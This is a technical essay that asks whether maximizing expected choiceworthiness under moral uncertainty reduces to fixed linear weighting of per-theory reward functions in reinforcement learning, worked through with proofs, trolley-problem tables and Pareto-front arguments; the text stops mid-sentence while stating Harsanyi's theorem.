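# Whether maximizing expected choiceworthiness amounts to a fixed linear weighting of ethical rewards

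## Moral theories as reward functions

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about which moral theory is right, and it can remain when all the facts are known. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives the example of Alice, who could spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on four bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. Even if Alice knows exactly what the money would do either way, she may not know whether she has a duty to give it up, because she doesn't know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are. Philosophers have proposed several rules for people in her position. Under one rule, which van de Poel (2025) calls popular in *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty*, she would score each option according to each theory, average each option's scores using the probabilities of the theories as weights, and choose the option with the highest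 average.

Engineers have a rule that looks the same. When a machine has to serve several goals, such as fast buses and clean air, its designer can most simply give each goal a weight and have the machine maximize the weighted sum of the scores. If the designer can write a moral theory down as another goal, then the philosophers' rule seems to be just a weighted sum with probabilities for weights. Checking this requires the definitions on both sides.

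### Credence and choiceworthiness

In MacAskill and colleagues' framework, a decision-maker picks one option from a list, where an option may be a single act or a whole plan of action. She assigns each of several moral theories a credence, the probability that it is right, and her credences sum to one. Each theory gives each option a choiceworthiness, a number representing the strength of the reasons to choose it. *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2026) formalizes this by defining a theory as a function from actions to real numbers and a credence function as one that maps each theory to a number strictly between zero and one.

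Choiceworthiness covers more than the goodness of consequences. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, the description of an outcome can include the act itself and who performed it. A theory that forbids killing with one's own hands can therefore assign killing a lower choiceworthiness than refraining, even when killing would result in fewer deaths.

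The numbers are partly arbitrary, as temperatures are. If a function $CW$ represents a theory, then so does $k \cdot CW + c$ for any positive $k$ and any $c$, so the zero point and the unit are free. The ratios between differences are meaningful. For example, on a given theory, the step from A to B may be three times as large as the step from B to C. The definition so far doesn't settle whether a step on one theory is larger than a step on another. Normalization is the attempt to settle this by putting the theories on a common scale.

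The expected-choiceworthiness rule (often abbreviated MEC, for "maximize expected choiceworthiness") applies once the theories share a scale. With credence $C_i$ in theory $i$, the expected choiceworthiness of an option $A$ is

$$EC(A) = \sum_i C_i \, CW_i(A),$$

and the rule is to choose an option for which this number is highest. The free zero points do no harm here, since adding a constant to one theory's scores raises the average of every option by the same amount. The free units do matter. Multiplying one theory's scores by ten has the same effect on the ranking as multiplying its credence by ten.

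MacAskill and colleagues argue for averaging over moral theories instead of following the most probable one. In their first case, an agent has 51% credence in a theory on which option A is permissible and option B is slightly wrong, and 49% credence in a theory on which A is gravely wrong and B is permissible. An agent who follows the more probable theory chooses A, and so runs a 49% risk of doing something gravely wrong in order to avoid doing something slightly wrong. In a second case, Susan is evenly split on whether the welfare of chimpanzees matters. Two of her options are each permissible on one view and extremely wrong on the other, and a third is slightly wrong on both. They argue that she should choose the third, although she is certain that it is wrong.

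These cases support trading credence off against stakes, but many rules other than a plain average would do that too. For the average itself, their argument is an analogy. Expected utility theory, which weights the value of each possible outcome by its probability, is the standard account of choice under uncertainty about facts, and they see no reason to treat moral uncertainty differently. It can make sense to assign probabilities to moral claims even if moral truths, if there are any, hold necessarily. The thousandth decimal digit of π is also fixed by necessity, but someone who hasn't computed it would still be sensible to pay up to 10 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the digit is a 7. They add the case of Sophie, who wonders whether a chicken is a person in the morally relevant sense and can't tell whether her doubt concerns what chickens experience or what makes something a person.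 It would be odd if she had to find out which doubt she had before she could decide whether to eat chicken. These arguments make the average a default, but a reader who rejects expected utility theory for ordinary risks can reject it for moral ones too.

### Rewards, policies and weights

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns, by acting and observing what follows, to collect as much reward as it can. Its usual model is the Markov decision process. At each time step the agent is in some state $s$ and takes an action $a$. The environment then moves to a next state $s'$ with a probability that depends only on $s$ and $a$, and a reward function $R(s,a,s')$ gives the agent a number. A policy is a rule for what the agent does, or with what probabilities, in each situation. In the definition that Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey of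 Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, use for a process without a fixed end, the return from time $t$ onwards is

$$R_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k+1}.$$

Here $r$ is the reward at each step, and the discount factor $\gamma$, which is at least zero and less than one, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps later counts for about a third as much. If the process ends after a known number of steps, one can usually add the rewards without discounting. The expected return of a policy is the probability-weighted average of the returns it could produce, and an ordinary agent looks for the policy that maximizes this single number.

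In the multi-objective version, the reward is a list of numbers, one per objective, and so is the expected return $\mathbf{V}^{\pi}$ of each policy $\pi$. "Best" then has no obvious meaning, because one policy may do better than another on the first objective and worse on the second. A policy can still be ruled out if another policy dominates it, which means the other does at least as well on every objective and strictly better on at least one. The policies that no other policy dominates form the Pareto front. When the objectives are moral theories, a policy on the front cannot be improved according to one theory without becoming worse according to another.

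Choosing a policy from the front requires a further principle. The oldest and simplest is linear weighting, or linear scalarization, which assigns each objective a fixed positive weight, with the weights summing to one, and maximizes $\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{V}^{\pi}$, the weighted sum of the expected returns. Roijers and colleagues illustrate it with a mine in which each policy yields different amounts of several minerals. The weights are the minerals' market prices, and the weighted sum is the total sale price.

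They use the same mine to show what linear weighting leaves out. Suppose one site yields only the first of two minerals, another yields only the second, and a third yields some of both but less in total. The owner may prefer the mixed site because it keeps two sets of clients partly satisfied. Yet if the mixed site is poor enough, no pair of prices makes it the most valuable of the three, even though neither of the other sites dominates it. A policy on the Pareto front is called supported if it maximizes some linear weighting, and unsupported if, like the mixed site, it maximizes none. For this reason, Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), who give each human value its own reward, warn in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* that a linear sum is easy to implement but may fail to capture the behaviour its designers intended.

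### A trolley problem with three options

The trolley problem illustrates how the weights work. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, built several versions of it as grid worlds, in which an agent moves square by square while a runaway trolley advances one square per time step. In the version used here, $X$ people stand on the main track. The agent can do nothing and let the trolley hit them, stand on a switch to divert the trolley to a side track with two people on it, or push a large man onto the rails, which stops the trolley and harms only him.

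The agent has credence in two theories. Utilitarianism is roughly the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being. Its score here is just a count of the people harmed. Deontology is the view that acts should be judged by whether they follow certain rules. Its score here includes only harm that the agent itself causes, with a heavier penalty for pushing a man than for diverting a trolley. The scores below are for ten people on the main track, with weight $w$ on utilitarianism and $1-w$ on deontology.

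| Option | Utilitarianism | Deontology | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | −1 | −4 | $3w - 4$ |
| Switch | −2 | −1 | $-w - 1$ |
| Do nothing | −10 | 0 | $-10w$ |

No option dominates another, so all of them are on the Pareto front. Switching scores higher than doing nothing when $-w - 1 > -10w$, which means $w > 1/9$. Pushing scores higher than switching when $3w - 4 > -w - 1$, which means $w > 3/4$. So doing nothing scores highest below 1/9, switching between 1/9 and 3/4, and pushing above 3/4, with ties at the two boundaries.

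If $w$ is a credence, an agent that divides its credence evenly between the two theories gets −2.5 for pushing, −1.5 for switching and −5 for doing nothing. Adding the weighted rewards is enough to make it switch, although neither theory ranks switching first. At 60% credence in utilitarianism it still switches, whereas an agent that followed only the theory it found most credible would push the man.

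The boundaries depend on $X$, the number of people on the track. Switching beats doing nothing once $w$ exceeds $1/(X-1)$, so with 101 people on the track, a credence in utilitarianism of just over 1% is enough. The middle range, where switching is the best act, shrinks as $X$ falls and disappears at $X = 7/3$. Ecoffet and Lehman allow fractional values of $X$, which is odd for a number of people but makes graphs easier to draw. When $X$ lies between 2 and 7/3, neither of the other two acts dominates switching, yet no weight selects it. Switching is then in the same position as the mixed site in the mine example, at least for an agent that can't toss a coin between the other two acts.

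The result also depends on the units. Multiplying the deontological scores by ten doesn't change the theory's ranking or any of its ratios, but an agent split evenly between the theories now gets −20.5, −6 and −5. It therefore does nothing, and ten people are harmed.

### The claim

MacAskill and colleagues assign choiceworthiness to options, while a learning agent takes many small steps, few of which matter morally on their own. Ecoffet and Lehman connect the two by giving each theory $i$ a choiceworthiness function $W_i(s,a,s')$ over single transitions, which takes the place of the reward function. The best policy according to that theory is then the one with the greatest expected sum of $W_i$ over time. Since an option can be a whole plan, a policy can count as an option, with its expected return under $W_i$ as its choiceworthiness.

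Treating moral theories as reward functions is a substantial assumption about what those theories are like, and not everyone in the field makes it. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) uses the "moral consideration" as its basic unit. Each moral consideration has its own notion of moral worth, way of combining worth across uncertain outcomes, and preference relation. A reward function is a special case of a moral consideration.

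Granted the assumption, the claim under examination is this. Once the theories share a scale, an agent that follows the expected-choiceworthiness rule is an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent with the single reward

$$R(s,a,s') = \sum_i C_i \, W_i(s,a,s').$$

The two agents rank all policies alike, because an average of sums equals the sum of the averages. The rule would then be a case of fixed linear weighting, with the credences as weights. "Fixed" means that the weights stay the same across time steps, situations, and decision problems. If they could change with every problem, the claim that the agent maximizes some weighted sum would be much weaker. Ecoffet and Lehman write down this summed reward and remark that ordinary reinforcement learning can optimize it easily. The rest of their work deals with the condition about the scale, which they doubt that theories as different as utilitarianism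 and deontology can meet.

The claim resembles reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which Roijers and colleagues discuss. Sutton's hypothesis is that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a single reward signal. The claim about moral uncertainty is narrower, since it concerns one rule and specifies the single reward that the rule amounts to maximizing.

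Whether maximizing expected choiceworthiness amounts to a fixed linear weighting determines whether the philosophy of moral uncertainty adds anything beyond the choice of weights. Roijers and colleagues argue that specialized multi-objective methods are useful when the weights are unknown at planning time, when people can't state them, or when the formula that combines the objectives isn't linear. If the weights are known and the formula is linear, one can add up the weighted objectives and run a standard algorithm. If the claim is true, the same approach works for a morally uncertain agent with settled credences and a settled scale. Moral philosophers' only contribution, though important, would then be to tell the designer where the weights come from.

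Maximizing expected choiceworthiness and applying a fixed linear weighting are less alike than the formula suggests, because their weights can mean different things. In the mine, a price of 0.6 is the value of a kilo of ore, and every kilo really is worth something. A credence of 0.6 is the probability that a theory is right, and Ecoffet and Lehman point out that only one of the ethical reward functions may turn out to be the true one. Szabo and Modgil mostly treat credences as the proportion of a population that endorses each theory. The summed reward is the same whichever of these the 0.6 represents. But prices change with the market, proportions change with opinion, and probabilities should change with evidence, so agents that start with identical weights may later have different ones.

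The claim also implies that the expected-choiceworthiness rule never selects a policy that no linear weighting selects, unless that policy ties with another. Someone who thinks a morally uncertain agent should sometimes take the mixed site, or divert the trolley when $X$ is 2.2, therefore has to reject the rule or deny that reward functions can represent the theories.

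## When the two rules coincide: the proof and its premises

The proof that a morally uncertain agent can maximize one summed reward takes five lines. A policy $\pi$ and the world's responses to it produce a sequence of states and actions, $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots$, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the probability-weighted average over all possible sequences. $V_i^\pi$ is the policy's expected return when the reward is theory $i$'s choiceworthiness function $W_i$. The proof assumes finitely many theories, whose scores are bounded and already share a scale.

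### The proof

$$
\begin{aligned}
EC(\pi) &= \sum_i C_i \, V_i^{\pi} && (1)\\
&= \sum_i C_i \, \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \, W_i(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big] && (2)\\
&= \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_i C_i \sum_t \gamma^t \, W_i(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big] && (3)\\
&= \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \sum_i C_i \, W_i(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big] && (4)\\
&= \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \, R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big] = V_R^{\pi} && (5)
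\end{aligned}
$$

Line 1 is the expected-choiceworthiness rule, with policies as the options. Line 2 writes out each expected return. Line 3 uses the linearity of expectation: a weighted sum of averages equals the average of the weighted sum. Line 4 changes the order of addition, summing the theories' scores within each time step before summing over time steps. The inner sum is the reward $R = \sum_i C_i W_i$, which Ecoffet and Lehman state but do not derive, and line 5 is the ordinary expected return for that reward. The equality holds for every policy, so the two rules rank all policies the same way, including ties, and have the same optimal policies.

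The two calculations give the same result in a version of the trolley case that involves chance. Suppose ten people are on the main track and the switch works only 80% of the time. Standing on the switch then has an expected utilitarian score of 0.8 × (−2) + 0.2 × (−10) = −3.6 and an expected deontological score of 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 0 = −0.8. At equal credences, the average is −2.2. An agent with the summed reward gets −1.5 if the switch works and −5 if it jams, so its expected reward is 0.8 × (−1.5) + 0.2 × (−5), which is also −2.2.

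The five-line proof does not require the $C_i$ to be probabilities. If they are the prices of minerals, the same steps give the derivation that Roijers and colleagues use for linear weighting. A standard theorem about single rewards therefore applies in both cases. When the process has no fixed end and the agent discounts later rewards, at least one optimal policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state. Under these conditions, an agent that follows the expected-choiceworthiness rule never needs to choose randomly between theories or remember which one it favoured last time.

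Line 1 is easy to misapply because all the expected returns in it must belong to the same policy. In one of Ecoffet and Lehman's trolley problems, a guard protects the large man, and the agent must lie to the guard before it can push the man. Suppose that four people are on the track, that the lie lowers the deontological score by 0.5, and that the push lowers it by a further 4. With equal credence in utilitarianism and deontology, doing nothing averages −2, lying and then pushing −2.75, and lying without pushing −2.25, so the agent should do nothing. Now suppose that a program scores the lie under each theory by assuming that the agent will then do whatever that theory ranks best. The lie scores −1 under utilitarianism, which favors pushing, and −0.5 under deontology, which favors not pushing. Its average is now −0.75, which is better than −2, so the agent lies. At the next step, pushing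 averages −2.5 and refraining −2, so the agent doesn't push, and its lie has saved no one.

Ecoffet and Lehman call this the illusion of control, a term from earlier work on systems of several agents. In their experiments, which combined the theories by voting, agents trained this way often lied and then failed to push. The mistake almost disappeared when the program scored each action by what the shared policy would actually do next.

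### The mean-reward theorem

In machine learning, Ramachandran and Amir had already reached the same conclusion in 2007 while working on a different problem. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* studies how a program can work out what reward an expert is maximizing by watching the expert act. The expert's behaviour usually fits many reward functions, so they assign a probability to each one. They conclude that a learner who doesn't know which reward function is right should follow the policy that is optimal for the mean reward function.

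They prove it by writing the rewards of all the states as a list $\mathbf{R}$. If $T^\pi$ is the table of probabilities with which policy $\pi$ leads from each state to each other state, then the policy's values in all the states are

$$\mathbf{V}^\pi(\mathbf{R}) = (I - \gamma T^\pi)^{-1}\mathbf{R}.$$

The matrix in front of $\mathbf{R}$ depends on the policy, the transition probabilities and the discount factor, but not on the rewards. A policy's value in any state is therefore a fixed linear combination of the rewards, so its average over uncertain rewards equals its value under the mean reward. If the candidate reward functions are moral theories and the probabilities are credences, the mean reward is $\sum_i C_i W_i$. Ramachandran and Amir let rewards depend only on the state, whereas the deontological score depends on what the agent did. Including the last action in the state removes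 this difference.

The theorem as they state it also makes a stronger claim, which doesn't hold in general. They measure a policy's loss by listing how far it falls short of the best possible value in each state, then taking the length of that list under some norm. They state that the optimal policy for the mean reward minimizes the expected loss under every norm. This is true when the norm adds up the shortfalls, but it can fail for Euclidean length. Suppose there are two equally likely reward functions, A and B, and two starting states, in each of which the agent goes left or right. In the first state, going left loses 9 if A is true and going right loses 10 if B is true. In the second, going left loses 10 if A is true and going right loses 9 if B is true. The optimal policy for the mean reward goes left in the first state and right in the second, and its loss has length 9 whichever reward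 is true. Going left in both states gives a loss of length about 13.5 under A and zero under B, for a lower average of about 6.7. This failure does not affect the equivalence with the expected-choiceworthiness rule, which needs only the step about expected value.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) adapts the relevant part of the result, stating that a policy maximizes expected return under an uncertain reward function if and only if it is optimal for the expected reward function.

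### Five premises

The proof relies on five premises, which can fail separately.

1. Every theory's choiceworthiness is a reward added up over time, and all the theories share one discount factor.
2. The theories agree on how the world responds to actions.
3. The theories' scales are fixed before the agent chooses a policy.
4. Nothing the agent observes changes its credences.
5. The agent is neutral about how value is spread across theories.

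Line 2 relies on the first premise when it replaces each theory's evaluation of a policy with a discounted sum. A theory that judges a life as a whole, or forbids something absolutely, may not be expressible as such a sum. Line 4 relies on the premise again when it takes $\gamma^t$ outside the sum over theories, which is possible only if every theory discounts at the same rate. Ecoffet and Lehman allow each theory its own discount factor and note that discounting has ethical implications, such as how much priority the present has over the future. Their experiments don't use discounting because the episodes are short enough not to need it. With unequal factors, the effective weight on theory $i$ at step $t$ is $C_i\gamma_i^t$, so a theory with a larger discount factor counts for relatively more as time passes.

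The step from line 2 to line 3 requires the theories to agree about the world. Line 2 has a separate expectation for each theory, and these can be merged into the single expectation in line 3 only if they use the same probabilities, as both theories did above when the switch worked 80% of the time. Hänni and Popper (2023) make the same assumption in *Constraints on rational decision-making under moral uncertainty*, where they treat moral theories as agreeing on all purely empirical matters. The assumption is natural for utilitarianism and deontology, since neither implies anything about how reliable a switch is. It is less natural for the moral outlooks people actually hold, which can include empirical beliefs. For example, someone who thinks harsh punishment is wrong may also believe that it doesn't deter crime.

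*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) studies an agent that acts for several people with different beliefs about the world. It proves that a policy that these people could not all agree to improve generally has to shift the weights on their goals as observations come in. The sum in line 1 still has fixed weights, as seen from the moment when the agent chooses its policy. But the agent can no longer get the same behaviour by adding the rewards together and planning with a single model of the world.

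The proof needs fixed scales at line 5, where $R$ must be the same function for every policy under comparison. One of Ecoffet and Lehman's methods divides each theory's scores by their spread, which is how much they typically vary between actions, averaged over the states the agent's policy visits. If the spreads stay constant, the method is a fixed linear weighting, with each weight equal to the theory's credence divided by its spread (apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero). If the spreads change with the policy, the reward that the policy is supposed to maximize changes too.

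$C_i$ has no time index in the proof because of the fourth premise. Ecoffet and Lehman assume this premise. They take credences as set by the designer's beliefs or by a survey, and leave to future research how an agent might revise them from experience. For an agent that updates its credences by Bayes' rule, however, the premise largely follows if the theories agree about the world. Bayes' rule raises the credence of a theory that gave a higher probability to what the agent saw. If "the world" includes everything the agent can observe, theories that agree about it give every observation the same probability, so no observation can favour one theory over another. Critch and Russell derive fixed weights for people with shared beliefs in the same way. The fourth premise still needs separate mention because credences can change in other ways. For example, a designer may reset them, or a theory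 may make predictions about people's moral intuitions that the shared model of the world leaves out.

Szabo and Modgil's recent method varies the weights without any learning, by adjusting the credences to the context of each action before taking the average. In an example with two rooms, the initial credences are 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology. The agent keeps these when it evaluates the right room but uses about 0.13 and 0.87 for the left room. If the adjustment depends only on the current state and action, one could still write the result as a single reward, $\sum_i C_i(s,a)\,W_i(s,a,s')$, and optimize it with an ordinary algorithm. The weights would still differ from one action to the next, so having a single reward is a weaker property than having a fixed linear weighting.

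Line 1 is neutral about how an option's scores are spread across theories. An option that scores −2 on both of two equally credible theories has the same expected choiceworthiness as one that scores −4 on one theory and 0 on the other. An agent that prefers the first option because it is never very bad is applying some curved function to the list of expected returns, not following the expected-choiceworthiness rule. A curved function can't in general be moved inside an expectation or a sum over time.

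Together the five premises are sufficient for the two rules to coincide, but none is necessary in a given case. An agent that violates one of them may still choose the policy that some fixed weighting would have chosen, especially if there are few options and one is clearly best. Showing that a violation matters therefore requires an example in which it changes the choice.

### Credences and importance weights

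Even when all five premises hold, credences and importance weights mean different things. Importance weights, like the prices in the mine, apply to objectives that all count, whereas at most one of the theories an agent gives credence to is right. This distinction is easy to lose in practice. According to *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025), the multi-objective model is a popular way to give a learning agent a moral dimension, and it records a linear rule only as a vector of weights.

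In Critch and Russell's construction, someone tosses a biased coin before the agent starts, and it lands on theory $i$ with probability $w_i$. The result determines which theory's scores are the real ones, and the agent never sees it. A policy's expected payoff is then the sum of its expected returns under each theory, weighted by $w_i$. So any fixed importance weights that sum to one can be read as credences about a hidden fact, and vice versa.

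The result the agent ends up with depends on what the weights represent. Switching the trolley at equal credences has an expected choiceworthiness of −1.5. That is the act's actual value if the weights are importance weights, but if they are credences, the actual value is either −2 or −1, depending on which theory is true.

The essay *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* replaces a reward that the agent cannot observe with its expected value. This leaves every policy's expected utility the same but can change its Bayesian regret, which is how far the policy is expected to fall short of what an agent who knew the truth could have achieved. In the trolley case with ten people on the track, an agent who knew that utilitarianism was true would push and get −1, and an agent who knew that deontology was true would do nothing and get 0, for an average of −0.5.

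| Option | Expected choiceworthiness | Regret, weights as credences | Regret, weights as importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | −2.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Switch | −1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Do nothing | −5 | 4.5 | 3.5 |

Switching is the best available act whether the weights are importance weights or credences. It has an expected regret of 1 only if they are credences, because importance weights involve no hidden truth. The two columns differ by the same amount in every row, so an agent that minimized expected regret would switch in either case.

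An observer therefore can't tell from an agent's choices which kind of weight the agent has, or even what the weights are unless the scales are already known. Hänni and Popper point out that changing the credences to any other positive values leaves the choices the same if the theories are rescaled to compensate. For example, an agent with credences of 0.6 and 0.4 makes the same choices as one with equal credences whose utilitarian scores are multiplied by 1.2 and whose deontological scores are multiplied by 0.8. Credence and scale affect choices only through their product. Hänni and Popper call procedures "extensionally equivalent" if they reach the same verdicts, even if they work differently internally.

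An observer who could look inside the programs might be able to tell them apart, since one may store several reward functions with a probability for each, while the other stores a single function. In a comment on a forum post by michaelcohen (2023), *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain*, the AI researcher Rohin Shah says he talks about uncertainty over utility functions because that is what the change to the code looks like. He agrees that the uncertainty makes a difference only while there is still information to gain. But the stored form isn't conclusive either, since a programmer could add up the functions in advance to save time and still think of the weights as credences.

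The clearest way to tell the two agents apart is to offer them the chance to learn which theory is true before they act. In the trolley case, an agent with equal credences should be willing to give up as much as one unit of choiceworthiness for this knowledge, because it would raise the agent's expected score from −1.5 to −0.5. An agent with importance weights should give up nothing, because it has no uncertainty about which theory is true. The prospect of learning later can also affect behaviour. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) finds that an agent that will learn its true reward function at some later time should trade off the average reward it collects before then against its ability to do well afterwards. Such an agent has a reason to keep its options open that an agent with importance weights lacks. The fourth premise rules out all such cases, so the two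 agents' behaviour is indistinguishable as long as all five premises hold.

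## Some weights for each problem, or the same weights for every problem

The claim that a rule for moral uncertainty reduces to linear weighting has a weak and a strong reading. On the weak reading, the policy the rule chooses in each problem is a best policy under some weighting of the theories, but the weighting may differ between problems. On the strong reading, a single weighting accounts for the rule's choices in every problem. The proof for the expected-choiceworthiness rule establishes the strong reading if its five premises hold, because the credences and the scales don't change with the options. Other aggregation rules may satisfy only the weak reading, and how easily they satisfy it depends on whether the agent may choose by tossing a coin.

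### Lotteries and convexity

With ten people on the main track, doing nothing scores −10 on utilitarianism and 0 on deontology, and switching scores −2 and −1. An agent that chooses between them by tossing a fair coin has an expected score of −6 on utilitarianism and −0.5 on deontology, halfway between the two acts. By changing the bias of the coin, the agent can reach any point on the line segment between them. The same holds for any two policies, so the set of achievable returns is convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points.

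When there are finitely many states and actions, the set is a polytope, a shape with flat sides and corners, such as a polygon. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves this for processes with a fixed number of steps, and *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) proves it for discounted processes without a fixed end. Deterministic policies achieve all the corners, as *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) also shows, and lotteries over these policies achieve the other points.

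Convexity guarantees that suitable weights exist. For any policy on the Pareto front, the points that are strictly better than its returns on every theory form a convex set, and none of them is achievable. The achievable returns also form a convex set, and a straight line (or a plane, with three theories) always fits between two convex sets that don't overlap. The direction perpendicular to that line gives weights under which no achievable point has a higher weighted sum than the chosen policy. None of the weights can be negative, because a better point with a large enough gain on that theory would then fall on the wrong side of the line.

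This argument allows some weights to be zero. If the achievable returns filled a disc, for example, the point furthest to the right would be on the Pareto front, but the only weighting that selects it ignores the second theory. A polytope has no such points. To prove this, Grand-Clément starts from the returns $R$ of a Pareto-optimal policy and looks for achievable returns $R'$ that are at least as good on every theory and have the largest possible sum. The only candidate is $R$ itself. The duality theorem of linear programming then supplies a number $\lambda_i \ge 0$ for each theory such that $R$ maximizes

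$$\sum_i (1+\lambda_i)\,R'_i$$

over all achievable returns. Each weight is at least one, so every theory counts. Conversely, a policy that maximizes a sum with positive weights must be Pareto-optimal, since a policy that dominated it would have a higher sum. For an agent that can use lotteries, then, the Pareto-optimal policies and the supported ones are the same, which Qiu and colleagues prove as well.

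The weak reading therefore covers rules that involve no addition. If an agent may randomize and its rule always leads to a Pareto-optimal policy, then there are implicit weights under which that policy is optimal. But calculating these weights usually requires first knowing what the rule chose, so they don't help predict the choice.

The weak reading holds even when the theories disagree about how the world works, as long as the agent has a memory. Grand-Clément analyses an example with two models of the world. In the first, action $a_1$ yields 1 and ends the process, while $a_2$ yields nothing and lets the agent choose again. In the second, $a_2$ yields 4 and ends the process, while $a_1$ yields nothing and lets the agent choose again. Each step of delay halves the value of a reward. An agent without a memory that tosses a fair coin at every step gets about 0.67 in the first model and 2.67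 in the second. An agent with a memory can plan to take $a_1$ and then $a_2$, which is worth 1 in the first model and 2 in the second, or the reverse, which is worth 0.5 and 4. If it picks the first plan with probability 1/3 at the outset, and the reverse otherwise, it gets about 0.67 in the first model and 3.33 in the second.

If policies can use memory, the set of achievable returns is convex whether or not the models agree, so every Pareto-optimal policy again has implicit weights. But when the models disagree, planning with the summed reward in a single model no longer works. Finding the best policy for two equally weighted models is then NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time.

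### A Pareto-optimal act that no weights select

The guarantee fails if the agent is not allowed to randomize. With 2.2 people on the main track, for example, neither of the other acts dominates switching, yet no weight selects it.

| Option | Utilitarianism | Deontology | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | −1 | −4 | $3w - 4$ |
| Switch | −2 | −1 | $-w - 1$ |
| Do nothing | −2.2 | 0 | $-2.2w$ |

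Switching beats doing nothing only if the weight $w$ on utilitarianism is above 5/6, and it beats pushing only if $w$ is below 3/4, so no weight makes switching best. Doing nothing is best up to $w = 10/13$, or about 0.77, and pushing is best above that. Switching comes closest to being best at $w = 10/13$, where it scores about −1.77 and the other two acts each score about −1.69.

Changing the units doesn't help. It changes the weight at which the agent goes from doing nothing to pushing, but it can't create a range of weights in which switching is best. The result also doesn't depend on using a fraction of a person. If 11 people are on the main track, 10 are on the side track and pushing harms 5, the utilitarian scores are all five times as large, and with the same deontological scores switching is still unsupported.

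The agent could also randomize, doing nothing with probability 5/6 and pushing with probability 1/6. The expected number of people harmed is 5/6 × 2.2 + 1/6 × 1 = 2, the same as for switching. The expected deontological score is 1/6 × (−4), about −0.67, compared with −1 for switching. The lottery therefore dominates switching. If the chance of pushing is 1/5, the lottery is strictly better on both theories, with scores of −1.96 and −0.8. So switching is no longer on the Pareto front once lotteries are available, and the weak reading holds again.

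Whether lotteries should be available is partly a moral question. Grand-Clément observes that randomizing leaves part of the decision to a random-number generator, which may be hard to explain to practitioners in a field such as healthcare. Explaining that a machine pushed a man in front of a trolley because of a die roll would be at least as hard. The lottery is better than switching only in expectation, and someone who cares about what the agent actually does may reasonably prefer switching.

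The case is consistent with the equivalence between the expected-choiceworthiness rule and a fixed weighting, because neither switches here, whatever the credences. It shows, however, that other rules can depart from linear weighting within a single problem. For example, a rule that picks the option whose lower score is highest would compare −4, −2 and −2.2 and switch. Without lotteries, that rule fails even the weak reading.

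Qiu and colleagues state the general result that, among deterministic policies, some Pareto-optimal ones may not maximize any weighted sum. In experiments, *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) found that linear weighting had trouble reaching solutions in the inward-curving parts of the Pareto front. Trying 11 weightings failed to recover the front, while an algorithm that tracks many undominated returns at once found most of it. These experiments isolate the effect of the front's shape less cleanly than the proof does, because the paper suggests that the weighting methods also lost some solutions during learning.

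### Flat stretches of the front

Every lottery on the front is supported, but the weights don't always determine which lottery the agent picks. With ten people on the track, switching, doing nothing and every lottery between them tie when the weight on utilitarianism is $w = 1/9$, where each scores −10/9. The agent does nothing if the weight is slightly lower and switches if it is slightly higher. A designer who wants the agent to toss a fair coin between the two can set the weight to exactly 1/9, but the agent is then indifferent, so it may toss the coin or always switch.

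Qiu and colleagues illustrate this with two actions, one worth 0.2 and 0.8 on two objectives and the other worth 0.8 and 0.2. At equal weights every lottery between them scores 0.5, and at any other weights one of the two actions scores highest. They prefer a rule named after Chebyshev. It measures how far a policy falls short of the best possible value on each objective, multiplies each shortfall by a weight, and makes the largest product as small as possible. If the second action has probability $p$, the shortfalls are $0.6(1-p)$ and $0.6p$ (leaving out a small constant that they add). With weights $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$, the largest product is smallest when $\lambda(1-p) = (1-\lambda)p$, so $p = \lambda$. A weight of 0.7 on the first objective therefore makes the agent choose the second action 70% of the time, and each lottery is the best choice at a different weight.

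*AETDICE* (2026) gives a similar case with three actions, where unequal linear weights select one of two extreme actions and equal weights leave the agent indifferent among all mixtures of them. Maximizing the sum of the logarithms of the expected returns selects only the even mixture. For agents that minimize long-run average costs, *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) finds that a corner of the polytope is always among the best policies under linear weights, but the optimum under a nonlinear rule may lie inside a face. Reaching such a point may require the agent to randomize in as many states as there are objectives.

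So a supported policy may be tied with infinitely many others. An agent that strictly prefers the even lottery to both options in it isn't maximizing a weighted sum, even though some weighted sum would permit the same behaviour.

### Harsanyi's theorem for moral theories

The strong reading needs an argument that doesn't look at one problem at a time. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about how a society should combine the preferences of its members, and Hänni and Popper apply it with moral theories in the place of people. The theorem concerns a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries over them, and it has three premises:

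- Each theory ranks lotteries in a way that satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the usual conditions for rational choice under risk. The theory's ranking then amounts to comparing the expected values of some function $u_i$ of the outcomes.
- The decision-maker's own ranking also satisfies these axioms, so it has a function $U$.
- If every theory ranks one lottery at least as high as another, so does the decision-maker. This is the Pareto condition.

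It follows that there are a constant $c_0$ and weights $c_i \ge 0$ such that

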